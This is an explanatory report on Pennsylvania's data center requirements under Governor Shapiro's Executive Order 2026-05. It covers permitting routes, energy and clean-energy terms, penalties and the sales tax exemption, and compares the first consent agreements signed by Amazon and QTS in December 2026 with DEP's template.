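# The December 2026 Agreements by Amazon and QTS to Follow Pennsylvania's Data Center Requirements

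## How Pennsylvania came to set requirements for data centers

On December 4, 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) announced that Amazon and QTS, a company that builds and leases out data centers, had signed four binding agreements to follow Governor Josh Shapiro's data center requirements. They were the first developers to sign, according to PA Environment Digest's *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers* (2026). The agreements cover three Amazon sites and one QTS site in Bucks, Luzerne and Schuylkill counties in eastern Pennsylvania.

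None of the four sites is near Pittsburgh. But Amazon's acceptance of the terms could set the standard for its later projects in Western Pennsylvania, as Jad reported in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements* (2026).

Eighteen months earlier, Shapiro was celebrating Amazon's plans and promising quick permits. Much of the argument since then has been about electricity bills and who decides where a data center goes. Both issues depend on rules and processes that few people outside the industry know.

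### Megawatts, capacity and the household bill

A Pennsylvania DEP fact sheet describes a data center as a secure, warehouse-style building that stores and processes digital information. An AI data center holds large numbers of specialized chips that train and run AI models. These chips draw far more electricity than the servers behind an ordinary website and give off heat that operators often remove with water.

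Developers and regulators usually give the size of a data center in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures how fast a site draws electricity, not how much it uses over a month. The rate matters because the grid stores little electricity, so power plants and lines have to be big enough for the busiest hour of the year. Shapiro's requirements apply to data centers above 25 megawatts, which includes all but the smallest, as Meyer noted in *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (2026). An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so 25 megawatts is roughly the average draw of 20,000 homes.

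PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market for Pennsylvania, all or part of a dozen other states, and Washington, D.C. PJM also holds auctions for "capacity," a commitment by power plants to be available when demand is highest. Customers pay for capacity through their bills.

Data centers can raise that cost for everyone else even if they pay for their own share. In an invented example, existing customers need 80 units of capacity at $100 each, for a total of $8,000. New data centers need another 20 units, and because power plants take years to build, the auction price rises to $150 for every unit. The data centers pay for their 20 units, but existing customers now pay $12,000 for the same 80.

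The preamble to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) cites PJM's independent market monitor, who attributed $29.4 billion in capacity charges over the last four auctions, or 46 percent of the total cost, to data centers. That figure covers the whole PJM region, not just Pennsylvania, and reflects a price cap that Shapiro negotiated. The preamble also cites a PJM forecast that peak summer demand will grow by 74,000 megawatts through 2045, mostly because of data centers.

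A household electric bill in Pennsylvania has two main parts:

- **Supply** pays for the electricity and for capacity. Customers can choose a supplier or take the default supply that their utility buys for them. Either way, the price follows PJM's wholesale markets, which the federal government regulates.
- **Delivery** pays for the local poles, wires and substations. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (PUC) decides what utilities such as PECO and PPL may charge for it.

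Long-distance transmission lines carry power to the local network, but Pennsylvania utilities generally include their cost in the supply price that customers use to compare offers.

A data center can raise customers' bills by making capacity scarcer, which raises the supply charge, or by requiring new lines and substations, whose cost the utility spreads over all its customers. A developer that pays for its own substation addresses the second problem but not the first. This is why Shapiro's requirements for developers include both bringing new power and paying for lines and substations.

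### Who approves a data center

DEP reviews a project's effects on air, water and land, and issues the environmental permits. Townships, boroughs and cities, not DEP, control where projects can be built. They decide through zoning what kinds of building may go where, and then approve or reject a developer's detailed plans. Much of what happened later depended on these decisions, called "local approvals."

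The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Josh Shapiro's early embrace of data centers* (2026) explained that local governments cannot ban data centers outright because Pennsylvania law expects each municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere. A Bucks County township supervisor told the paper that residents "don't understand that we just cannot say no."

Until August 2026, a developer could obtain state permits, including the one for moving earth, and break ground before the township had approved the zoning. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that this happens with all sorts of projects, and local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has started.

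### From fast permits to binding requirements

Shapiro, a Democrat, came into office promising that state government would "move at the speed of business." In November 2024 he created the Permit Fast Track Program for large and complicated projects. A state office would coordinate the agencies involved, set timelines and post each project's progress on a public dashboard. Applications would still get the same review as any other, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Creating the PA Permit Fast Track Program* (2024). One of the three pilot projects was Project Hazelnut, a 1,300-acre data center campus in Luzerne County. Data centers later made up more than half of the projects in the program, according to Malone's *Shapiro's pivot* (2026).

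On June 9, 2025, Amazon said it would spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania, starting with Salem Township in Luzerne County and Falls Township in Bucks County, and would create at least 1,250 permanent jobs. Amazon's investment was the largest private investment in the state's history, and Governor Shapiro declared Pennsylvania "all in on AI." The state added $10 million for workforce training, none of it going directly to Amazon, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro*.

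The Philadelphia Inquirer credited the deal to the fast permits and tax break the state could offer. The legislature passed the tax break in 2021, before Shapiro became governor. It exempts qualifying data centers from the 6 percent sales tax on their equipment. The state expects it to cost more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 budget year.

Shapiro announced the first conditions, called Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID), in his budget address of February 3, 2026. They asked developers to bring their own power, deal openly with local residents, hire and train local workers, and protect the environment, especially water. In return, developers would get "speed and certainty in permitting" and access to tax credits, according to the speech as quoted in City & State PA's *Gov. Josh Shapiro's new data center standards reflect new reality* (2026).

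The full standards came out on May 27. At this stage they were voluntary: a developer could ignore them and still apply for permits, but it would have to do without the state's help. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards* set out what a project had to promise in order to earn certification:

- **Energy.** The developer would build, bring online or buy enough new capacity to cover the project's demand, generally in the same part of PJM's grid, and pay for the connections and upgrades the project made necessary. A rising share of the electricity would come from sources in Pennsylvania that the state counts as clean, up to 32 percent in 2035.
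- **Openness.** The developer would hold public meetings, consult local officials early, and disclose who would use the data center, how much power it would need at its peak and how much water it would take.
- **Jobs and investment.** The minimums were $250 million in new investment, 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages, and 50 permanent jobs paying at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. The developer would also sign community benefit agreements, which are contracts promising money or services to the place that hosts the project.
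- **Environment.** The developer would limit water and energy use and either install batteries or meet strict emissions standards for its backup generators.

Certified projects could enter the Fast Track permitting program. Shapiro also asked the legislature to change the law so that only certified projects would receive the sales tax exemption, a more valuable benefit, and the state could recover the money if a developer broke its promises. The Democratic-majority House passed the GRID rules as a bill, but the Republican-majority Senate never voted on it. Without the bill, a developer that turned down the standards kept its tax exemption and lost only access to Fast Track.

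Meanwhile, the Fast Track program was becoming an embarrassment. In May, Shapiro visited Archbald, a borough of about 7,500 people in Lackawanna County, where developers had proposed six data center campuses with 51 buildings. One developer wanted to build next to the local ball fields. That month, his administration removed one Archbald development, Project Gravity, from the program for failing to engage properly with the community.

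On August 18, Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05, which tied the GRID rules to state permits and to the tax exemption. It also removed every data center from Fast Track. In the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro's Remarks as Prepared for Delivery at the Signing Ceremony*, he said Fast Track had worked for a drug company's factory and a redeveloped refinery but was "not right for this kind of development." From then on, his administration called the standards the GRID Requirements.

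### How many projects there are

Shapiro argued that most of the proposals alarming residents were speculative, without financing, access to power or a technology company waiting to move in. DEP's figures give this some support. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), public databases listed over 100 projects in August, and 58 had been in contact with DEP about permits. Only 15 had applied for at least one permit, and five had all the permits needed for their first phase.

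The order that Shapiro signed the same day says that 20 proposed facilities had applied for DEP permits, not 15. Neither document explains the difference. The simplest guess is that 15 were still waiting for permits and another five had finished, although the press release reads as if the five were among the 15. Robinson's *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts* (2026), a later set of slides by a deputy chief of staff to the governor, does not settle the question. One page lists 17 projects in active permitting and four with their first-phase permits, and another lists 20 and five. It seems safest to say that between 15 and 20 projects had applied by August. On any of these counts, most of the 100 had not.

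The totals for the whole state vary even more, mainly because the trackers count different things. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *New state data center map has critics* (2026) compared four of them in late October. DEP's own map had 73 sites, some of them unconfirmed. A private citizen's website had 93, including 20 that developers had withdrawn or officials had rejected. The nonprofit FracTracker Alliance had 112, including 11 cancelled or suspended. Cleanview, a market research company, had 261 because it counted each building separately; its total by campus was 57. Cleanview also listed 16 data centers in operation. Shapiro's statement in August that none was running in the state referred only to AI data centers.

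Applications kept coming after the order. By November, DEP said "about 25" projects were in permitting, and Marcellus Drilling News' *PA DEP's "About 25" Data Centers* (2026) found 27 in the data behind the state's map. The four signed agreements cover a small part of that list.

### Public opinion and the governor's race

Pennsylvanians were almost evenly split over data centers the year Shapiro welcomed Amazon. In a late 2025 survey by Emerson College Polling, 38 percent favored building them in the state and 35 percent were opposed. Fewer supported having one nearby (34 percent for, 42 percent against), and 44 percent did not know whether anyone had built or proposed one in their area.

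In February 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 68 percent of the state's registered voters would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 81 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. By July, opposition had reached 74 percent, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). The jump from 42 to 68 percent probably overstates the change, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. The February and July figures are comparable, but sampling error could account for much of the small rise between them. National polling shows a clearer increase. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reported that opposition to new data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, based on two identical surveys by the Annenberg Policy Center.

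Shapiro was running for reelection that November. A Quinnipiac poll found that 56 percent of voters approved of his work as governor, but only 24 percent approved of how he was handling data centers. His Republican opponent, State Treasurer Stacy Garrity, attacked his support for Amazon and other data center projects in her first television ad, and called his new requirements a "flip flop." Shapiro's campaign ran ads pointing out that she had described the Amazon investment as "great news" in 2025.

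It is unclear how much the election influenced the August order. Shapiro led by 53 to 40 percent shortly before he signed it, so he was under little electoral pressure himself, though Democrats further down the ballot were more vulnerable. In a video that Quinlan quoted in *Data-center tracker website shows status of builds in Pennsylvania* (2026), Shapiro said that residents' "comments, letters, and texts" had made him look again. On October 28, six days before the vote, Malone reported that none of the data center projects formerly on Fast Track had signed up to the new requirements.

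## What the executive order requires of developers

Executive Order 2026-05 lets developers choose whether to sign a Consent Order and Agreement (a "consent agreement"), a contract that DEP can enforce like any of its other orders. A developer that refuses can still apply for permits and build, but it will probably wait longer for the permits, and it loses the sales tax exemption. Power Magazine's *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs* reports that Shapiro said at the signing ceremony that "these are not voluntary standards," which is true only for developers that sign.

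### The two permit routes

A data center usually needs several DEP permits, including ones for earthmoving, wastewater and backup generator exhaust. Developers prefer to seek these permits and local approvals at the same time because either process can take years. Under the order, they can continue to do so only if they sign an agreement to follow the state's data center requirements.

In the text that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office published, a developer on the signing route has three steps to complete before it files any new application:

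1. It tells DEP what it plans to build and gives notice that it intends to comply with the GRID Requirements.
2. It meets DEP to go over the permits it will seek, the dates of its local approvals, and the terms of an agreement.
3. It signs a consent agreement for that project, which the two sides negotiate from DEP's template.

DEP then reviews each application as it arrives, but it cannot issue a permit until the developer has shown that it holds every local approval and that the project fits the local comprehensive plan, which sets out how the municipality expects to grow. A project with facilities in two townships needs the approval of both. DEP writes the GRID Requirements into the conditions of each permit it issues, as far as the law allows.

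For a developer that does not sign, DEP will not start reviewing applications until the local approvals are in. The developer must also have any authorization it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026) that these can include approvals from the Delaware and Susquehanna River Basin Commissions. DEP then issues no permits until it has received and reviewed every application the project needs, so one late application delays all the others. A developer with a missing document would have to wait, but the order does not require it to start over, contrary to Meyer's report.

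A developer that signs can go through DEP's review while it seeks local approvals, but one that does not sign must get local approvals first. In a hypothetical case where local approvals take 18 months and DEP's review takes 12, the developer that signs could have its permits in month 18, and the other would get them in month 30 at the earliest. The real gap could be larger. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania told Utility Dive that the order would weed out speculators because they would not "want to spend five years in the permitting process."

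Signing is also required to keep access to two programs that put pressure on DEP to decide on time. PAyback refunds an applicant's fee if DEP misses its deadline, and the Permit Decision Guarantee commits DEP to a timetable. Even for developers that sign, the time limits start to run only when the local approvals are in.

Some accounts of the order blur the difference between reviewing a permit application and issuing the permit. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026) says that developers that sign first obtain their local approvals, and that DEP "may then review applications." The opening of the Pennsylvania Governor's Office press release gives the same impression and also suggests that DEP will review applications only from developers that sign, though the release later describes both routes correctly. The distinction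 matters because an earlier start on review is most of what a developer gains on permits by signing.

On both routes, the municipality has to approve the project before the state does. A developer can therefore no longer break ground while the township is still deciding. But the environmental nonprofits Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture explained in *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* that the township gains no new power to refuse a project and residents get no vote on it. They advised communities to update their zoning quickly, because a developer has to meet only the local rules in force when it applies.

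### Which projects and applications the order covers

The permit rules apply to data centers with peak demand of more than 25 megawatts, and only to applications that developers submit after August 18, 2026, even if the project began earlier. If a developer applied for an earthmoving permit in June and an air permit for the same project in October, DEP would handle the first under the old rules and the second under the new ones.

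*Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, by the lawyers Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, notes that a project already in DEP's queue in August may still have to choose between the two routes, because developers often file a project's applications at different times. Developers also tend to build large campuses in phases, each with its own permits. Many projects that began before the order will probably come under it eventually. Permits that DEP had already issued remain valid.

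The order does not apply to "related non-data center infrastructure," according to Robinson's slides. This exemption could include a power line or a separate power plant, but the slides give no examples.

DEP's template also makes some allowance for projects that were well advanced. A developer can use an addendum that replaces part of the energy terms if, by August 18, it had applied for a DEP permit for a data center above 25 megawatts and had signed a binding contract with a utility for electric service or transmission costs.

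### New power to match the data center's demand

The template runs to 33 pages, and its energy terms are the most demanding. *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a guide for developers and utilities by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the fullest account of them.

A developer that signs must build, bring online or buy enough new capacity to cover the data center's full peak demand, which is its demand in the busiest hour. It must also obtain enough new energy, measured in megawatt-hours, to cover everything the data center uses in a year. A power plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons could supply a lot of capacity but very little energy.

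Take a campus with a peak demand of 500 megawatts that runs at 80 percent of its peak on average. Its developer would need 500 megawatts of new capacity. Its average draw would be 400 megawatts, roughly that of 320,000 homes, and there are 8,760 hours in a year:

500 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 3,504,000 megawatt-hours

The developer would therefore also need about 3.5 million megawatt-hours of new energy each year. It has to match its total use over the year, not its use in each hour, so extra solar power from a July afternoon could offset electricity that the campus used on a January night, when some other plant was running. The capacity rule is meant to deal with the hours when supply is tight.

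The annual energy rule seems to have arrived with the template. The voluntary version from May, in Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, asked developers for new capacity but did not separately ask them to match their yearly use. (DCED is the state's Department of Community and Economic Development.)

Lawyers and officials often call the power that qualifies "incremental." The May standards defined it as "new or otherwise incremental" generation, which leaves some room for additions to existing plants. The definition seems to rule out contracts for power that a plant is already selling to the grid. If a data center buys that power, other customers have to replace it, and the region is no better supplied. Utility Dive quoted analysts at the investment bank Jefferies as saying the order "should further close the door" to long-term sales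 from existing plants to data centers in Pennsylvania.

The new supply must normally be in the same "locational deliverability area" as the data center. PJM divides its territory into these areas because its lines can carry only a limited amount of power between them. A developer can use a plant elsewhere if it shows that the power can reliably reach the data center.

A developer that signs also agrees to pay for the lines, substations and other upgrades that its project makes necessary, even if the project is only part of the reason for them. It can show this through a contract with its utility, on terms at least as strict as the PUC's model rules for very large customers. The order separately directs the governor's energy affordability counsel to press the PUC for changes in what utilities charge. Unless the developer has already given DEP a building design, it must also make buildings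 of more than 100,000 square feet ready for rooftop solar panels, though it does not have to install them.

### What counts as clean energy

Part of the electricity must be what the template calls "Clean Firm Energy." By Morgan Lewis's reading, this clean energy share is a percentage of the data center's annual use, and it rises in two steps. For the 500-megawatt campus, it would work out as follows:

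| Period | Clean energy share | Megawatt-hours a year | Average output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 350,400 | 40 megawatts |
| 2030–2034 | 14.5% | 508,080 | 58 megawatts |
| From 2035 | 32% | 1,121,280 | 128 megawatts |

Meyer quoted the phrase "dispatchable, clean firm energy resources" and reported that it includes nuclear, hydroelectric and solar power, as well as "clean hydrogen-fueled energy generation." This list is broader than the phrase, which suggests low-pollution power available at any hour. Operators can turn up a dispatchable plant when people need more electricity, but they can't do this with a solar farm on its own. Fair Shake and PennFuture's examples include geothermal plants and fossil fuel plants that capture their carbon. At the signing, Shapiro mentioned solar, advanced nuclear and battery storage.

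Bockis and colleagues describe the category more narrowly, as energy from "renewable or battery energy storage systems." Read literally, this excludes nuclear power, but it is probably loose shorthand rather than a different reading of the template, since the other accounts all include nuclear in some form. The energy sources must also be in Pennsylvania, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026).

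None of these lists includes an ordinary gas plant. But the clean energy minimum covers only part of the supply, and the template appears to let the developer choose the fuel for the rest. A new gas plant could therefore provide up to 90 percent of the campus's electricity in 2027 and 68 percent in 2035.

A developer that falls short can make an "alternative compliance payment" instead. Pennsylvania already has a similar system for utilities and electricity suppliers that miss their alternative energy quotas, under the Pennsylvania Code's *Alternative compliance payments*. The law firms' summaries of the template do not give a rate for data centers, so it is hard to know how much pressure the share puts on them. If the state charges by the megawatt-hour and the example campus buys no clean energy, every $10 in the rate would cost the campus about $3.5 million in 2027 and about $11.2 million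 in 2035. If the rate were lower than the extra cost of clean power, a developer might choose to pay rather than meet the share.

### Jobs, neighbors and the environment

The job and investment minimums are the same as in May. The template requires the developer to fill the 50 permanent jobs within four years of the data center's opening. After that, the developer must pay its full-time employees at least $1.5 million a year in total. This payroll minimum would matter only if most of the jobs were unfilled, because it averages $30,000 for each of the 50 jobs, and those jobs must already pay well above the state's average wage.

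The developer must also give DEP a plan for hiring and training Pennsylvanians, including through apprenticeships.

Some of the terms about neighbors are stricter than in May, when the state asked developers for good-faith talks about a community benefit agreement. Under the template, the developer must offer one to the municipality and the county. The offer must cover, among other things, noise, lighting, traffic, landscaping, emergency services and money for local priorities. The order sets no minimum payment and leaves DCED to prepare advice for local governments on what to ask for. The developer does not have to negotiate with residents' groups.

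A developer must hold in-person public meetings beyond those the law already requires, and consult neighboring municipalities as well as the host. Residents must have a chance to comment on noise, the look of the buildings and how much they will spoil the view. These duties can pass to later owners, tenants and contractors, which matters because one company often builds a data center and another fills it with computers.

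The environmental terms deal mostly with water and air. A developer needs a water plan, and it must recycle water and use closed-loop cooling "where feasible," a condition that leaves a good deal open to negotiation. Closed-loop cooling reuses the same water, so the site takes less from rivers or the public supply. The developer must also get outside certification of the building's energy and water efficiency. Under the May standards, acceptable certifications included a gold rating or better from LEED, a widely used green building program.

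For backup power, a developer can install batteries or other zero-emission storage, or generators with pollution controls equivalent to Tier 4, the strictest federal class for new diesel engines of this kind. The generators may run only in emergencies and for legally permitted testing and maintenance. The developer must also place at least three air-quality monitors at or near the site and make the readings public. The May standards did not include this requirement. Further measures apply in environmental justice areas, which are communities where the state considers pollution and other disadvantages especially serious.

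Developers that do not sign must follow only the existing state and local rules. The order tells DEP to consider whether those rules are adequate for backup generators, including where many of them could run at once. Any new regulations could apply to developers whether or not they sign.

### Penalties and room to negotiate

The template sets penalties in advance so that DEP does not have to argue over the amount each time. Accounts of the amounts differ greatly. Bockis and colleagues, Fair Shake, and PennFuture give a range of $25,000 to $100,000 a day. Morgan Lewis reports the same daily range for breaking the core energy terms, but for each megawatt of rated capacity, and a flat $25,000 a day for other violations.

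The first reading gives a maximum of $100,000 a day for the 500-megawatt campus, and the second gives between $12.5 million and $50 million a day. Morgan Lewis's version is more likely to be correct because it separates the two kinds of violation and explains where each amount applies.

The penalty amounts are in brackets in the template, which means DEP and the developer settle them for each project. Amazon and QTS later agreed to pay a flat $25,000 a day for any violation, PA Environment Digest reported. Their agreements also set the 32 percent clean energy share for 2036, a year later than the template does.

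Besides imposing fines, DEP can audit a developer's compliance, remove the project from the quicker permit route, and in some cases revoke permits. By signing, the developer gives up its right to appeal the agreement's terms.

The template is best read as DEP's opening position. Robinson acknowledged "some flexibility built in" in slides, and Bockis and colleagues expected that not every term would apply to every project. They also thought the first agreements could shape what DEP expected from later developers.

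### The sales tax exemption

For some developers, the tax rule may be a stronger reason to sign than the permits. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and other eligible equipment saves $60 million through the exemption, but under the order it qualifies only if it accepts the GRID Requirements. Under its new guidelines, the Department of Revenue will not acknowledge an application that lacks a signed consent agreement. It can also cancel a developer's certificate and recover the tax if the developer does not comply with the order.

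Shapiro had asked the legislature for this condition but had not gotten it. DLA Piper warned that the order's changes to permitting, also made without legislation, might face a legal challenge.

The order limits the permit rules to data centers above 25 megawatts but, as Morgan Lewis noted, does not limit the tax rule in this way. The developer of a smaller data center could therefore apply for DEP permits in the usual way and still need a consent agreement to get the tax exemption.

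It is also somewhat unclear how the order affects 14 data center locations, open or in development, that already held certificates in August. Meyer reported that the state would not take back exemptions it had already granted. But the order does not expressly protect these locations, and the department could conceivably cancel their certificates if their owners ignored the new requirements.

### Nondisclosure agreements and annual reports

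Nondisclosure agreements have often kept the public from learning which company would use a data center and what terms it had obtained. The order forbids agencies under the governor from using these agreements for data center projects. Those the state had already signed remain in effect, according to Meyer. The ban does not cover counties, townships or boroughs, so a developer can still ask local officials to keep information secret while they consider its zoning. However, a developer that signs a consent agreement must disclose the names of the project's owners, operators and tenants.

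The order also covers data centers that are already running, whose operators must send DEP a report on the previous calendar year by July 1 each year, starting in 2027. The Fiscal Code, an existing state law, imposes this duty whether or not a data center has a consent agreement or meets the 25-megawatt threshold, so the duty should apply to older data centers as well as the new AI campuses.

The report must show, month by month, how much electricity the data center used and where it came from, how much natural gas it burned, and how much water it used. For water, the operator must also identify the source, give the highest daily demand and state whether the water was for cooling. The operator must estimate the site's energy and water needs for the following year, and name the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half of it.

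The order requires operators only to submit the figures to DEP. Fair Shake and PennFuture noted that it does not say whether or where DEP will publish them, and suggested that residents who cannot find a report file a request under Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know Law. DLA Piper, however, told its clients that they would be disclosing the figures "to the public."

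## What Amazon and QTS agreed to

DEP announced the first four consent agreements three and a half months after Shapiro signed the order. Amazon signed for sites in Salem, Falls and Kline townships, and QTS signed for a separate campus in Salem Township. DEP posted the signed agreements on its website. In August, Fair Shake and PennFuture were unsure whether the public would be able to see such documents without filing a records request.

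The agreements share most of their terms, but their electricity terms differ by site. According to DEP's announcement, which PA Environment Digest reproduced, Amazon's Kline site and the QTS site will get their power from new sources. For its Salem and Falls sites, for which it already had contracts to buy power, Amazon has promised $300 million over five years to lower other customers' electricity costs.

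Amazon builds data centers for its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet. QTS owns data centers, including their power and cooling systems, and leases them to companies that bring their own computers. Funds run by the investment firm Blackstone bought QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion. DEP's announcement did not name a tenant for the QTS campus, though the template requires developers to disclose who will occupy their buildings.

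### Two campuses in Salem Township

Salem Township is a rural community in Luzerne County. Its supervisors took four votes that DEP listed as local approvals for the two projects:

- **May 28, 2024:** They amended the zoning ordinance to permit data centers.
- **July 2024:** They approved Amazon's master plan, which sets out the general layout of its campus.
- **July 2026:** They approved a master plan for QTS.
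- **October 27, 2026:** They amended the zoning ordinance again to allow data centers in more of the township.

Amazon's campus covers about 1,020 acres, according to a public notice in the Press Enterprise (2025) about sewage from its first phase. The notice described the township's approval of the master plan as conditional. A developer with conditional approval generally still has to meet a list of requirements, and a large campus often needs a more detailed plan for each phase. DEP nevertheless said that all four projects had the local approvals they needed to move forward. It did not say in its announcement whether later phases would need further votes.

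The October vote created a data center district of 4,500 acres, more than four times the size of Amazon's campus. 4-3 Glennbrook Group had brought together 194 families that own land there and hoped to sell it for $1.4 billion, according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026). The supervisors had already approved Amazon's and QTS's master plans, so the larger district may matter more to future developers than to them.

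Amazon's campus is next to the Susquehanna nuclear power plant. In June 2025 the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, announced that it would sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042 for this campus and possibly others in Pennsylvania. DEP did not name Amazon's earlier contracts in its announcement, but the Talen deal is very likely one of them. The plant has run since the 1980s, so its power would probably not count as new under the template's ordinary terms.

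QTS, by contrast, has agreed to use electricity from new power plants. The template allows these plants to be elsewhere and supply the campus through the ordinary power lines, although DEP described the arrangement as an alternative to "relying on the existing grid." DEP's announcement gave no fuel, location, size or opening date for the new power, either for QTS or for Amazon's Kline site, so it is hard to tell whether the new plants will be ready when the data centers open.

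The announcement also gave no peak demand for any of the four sites. Amazon's backup generators give a rough idea of how much power its first buildings in Salem Township need. In January 2026, DEP approved 53 diesel generators there, including 48 of 2.75 megawatts each, according to PA Environment Digest's *DEP Approves Air Quality Permit For Installation Of 53 Emergency Power Generators* (2026). All 53 together can produce about 135 megawatts. Data center operators usually install more backup power than they expect to need, so the buildings these generators serve probably draw somewhat less than that.

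### Amazon in Falls Township

The Falls Township site is in Bucks County, on land that was once part of a U.S. Steel plant. DEP's announcement dated the supervisors' unanimous approval to March 24, 2026, but linked to a township document dated March 24, 2025.

The 2025 date is almost certainly correct. Amazon reported in a presentation on the project that it had invested at least about $827 million in Falls Township by December 2025, and a company would be unlikely to spend that much on a campus that the township had not yet approved. DEP had also approved 76 diesel generators for the site by July 2025, according to Pennsylvania DEP's *Information Sheet*, but this proves little by itself because DEP could at that time issue permits before a township had approved a project.

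Jad also described Amazon's projects as in "three northeastern counties." Luzerne and Schuylkill counties are in the northeast, but Bucks County, where the Falls project is located, is in the southeast, next to Philadelphia. Pennsylvania DEP's *DEP's Role & Permit Procedures* (2026) shows that the agency's Southeast Regional Office held a public meeting about the Falls project in July 2026. The location matters for the $300 million because PECO delivers electricity in and around Philadelphia, while PPL serves Salem Township.

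Besides its contracts to buy power, Amazon has a service agreement with the local utility for the Falls site. In the same presentation, Amazon said that very large customers must pay a minimum bill and a larger share of transmission system costs. If they use less electricity than they planned, they cover the shortfall.

Suppose a utility builds a substation for a 300-megawatt data center that ends up drawing only 100 megawatts. With a minimum bill, the data center keeps paying for the substation. Otherwise, the utility might have to recover much of the cost from its other customers. A minimum bill does not add power plants, however.

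### Amazon in Kline Township

Kline Township, in Schuylkill County, was not among the first sites that Amazon named in 2025. The public could learn about the project at two evening meetings on June 30 and July 1, 2026 (Parker, 2026, *Meeting set for Kline Township data center plans*). The township supervisors unanimously approved the campus on September 30, making it the only one of the four projects to receive its main local approval after the executive order.

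Amazon then reached a separate deal with the county. On November 25, nine days before DEP's announcement, all three county commissioners voted to accept $15.5 million from the company (Parker, 2026, *Schuylkill approves $15.5M Amazon payment*). The money will support local nonprofits, preserve farmland and help stabilize the county's finances, according to *Kline data developer to pay $15.5M in Schuylkill* (Parker, 2026).

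DEP said that Amazon and QTS had signed community benefit agreements for every site. The county payment is probably part of that arrangement in Kline, because the template requires developers to offer agreements to both the county and the municipality. The payment also indicates what a county can negotiate when neither the order nor the template sets a minimum.

### The $300 million pledge

Amazon's pledge covers the Salem and Falls sites together and averages $60 million a year. DEP called the money "additional," meaning it comes on top of what Amazon must pay for the lines, substations and other equipment its projects need.

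Amazon has 60 days to send DEP a proposal for using the money. If the 60 days began on the day of the announcement, the proposal is due on February 2, 2027. The money's stated purpose is to lower electricity costs for PECO and PPL customers, so customers of the state's other electric utilities would not benefit directly.

The value to an individual household depends heavily on practical details, most of which are still open. Amazon could propose a small credit on every customer's bill or larger payments to low-income households. It could also pay for insulation and efficient appliances, which would lower some customers' bills for longer but reach fewer people. DEP did not explain in its announcement how the two utilities' customers would share the money, or what would happen if it disliked Amazon's proposal.

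The pledge appears to replace at least part of the template's requirement for new power. DEP did not say so, but it promised new generation only for the other two sites and gave Amazon's earlier contracts as the reason for the payment. DEP also said both companies would pay the full cost of new generation "needed to serve their projects." If Amazon's existing contracts cover the demand at Salem and Falls, that wording may not require any new generation there.

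Amazon may have used the template's addendum for well-advanced projects. The addendum requires an earlier permit application and a binding utility contract. Both of Amazon's older sites had received DEP air approvals by August 18, and Amazon has described a utility contract for Falls.

However, DEP attributed the special terms to Amazon's power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular plant or supplier. The addendum refers to contracts with the utility that delivers the electricity, and a company can have one kind of contract without the other. DEP may have described the addendum loosely, or it may have agreed to an exception that the template did not provide for. Morgan Lewis's account of the addendum does not include any payment to customers, so the $300 million was probably agreed in the negotiations.

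### How the terms compare with the template

The largest changes are to power, the clean energy date and the penalty. Many of the other terms look much as they did in August.

| Term | DEP's template | Signed agreements, as DEP summarized them |
|---|---|---|
| New power | Enough new capacity for peak demand and enough new energy for annual use | New generation for Kline and QTS; $300 million for the two Amazon sites with earlier contracts |
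| Clean energy share | 10% from 2027, 14.5% from 2030, 32% from 2035 | 32% by 2036 at all four sites |
| Lines and substations | Developer pays the costs its project causes | Developer pays the full cost |
| Construction jobs | At least 200, at prevailing wages | At least 200 "good-paying" jobs at each site |
| Permanent jobs | 50 within four years of opening, at 125% or more of the state's average wage | 50 full-time jobs at each site once it is operating |
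| New investment | At least $250 million | At least $250 million at each site |
| Community benefit agreement | Developer must offer one to the municipality and county | In place for every site; QTS will improve its own |
| Water | Water plan, with recycling and closed-loop cooling "where feasible" | Conservation measures, and evidence that the site does not harm the supply for other users |
| Outside checks | Certification of the building's energy and water efficiency | Verification of energy, water, workforce and investment commitments |
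| Penalty | $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for core energy violations; $25,000 a day for others | $25,000 a day for any violation |

Under Morgan Lewis's reading of the template, $25,000 a day would be one five-hundredth of the minimum penalty if the 500-megawatt campus in the earlier example broke its core energy terms. If Bockis and colleagues are right that the template's range covers the whole site, DEP accepted the bottom of its own range. On either reading, the companies got the template's lowest figure for every kind of violation.

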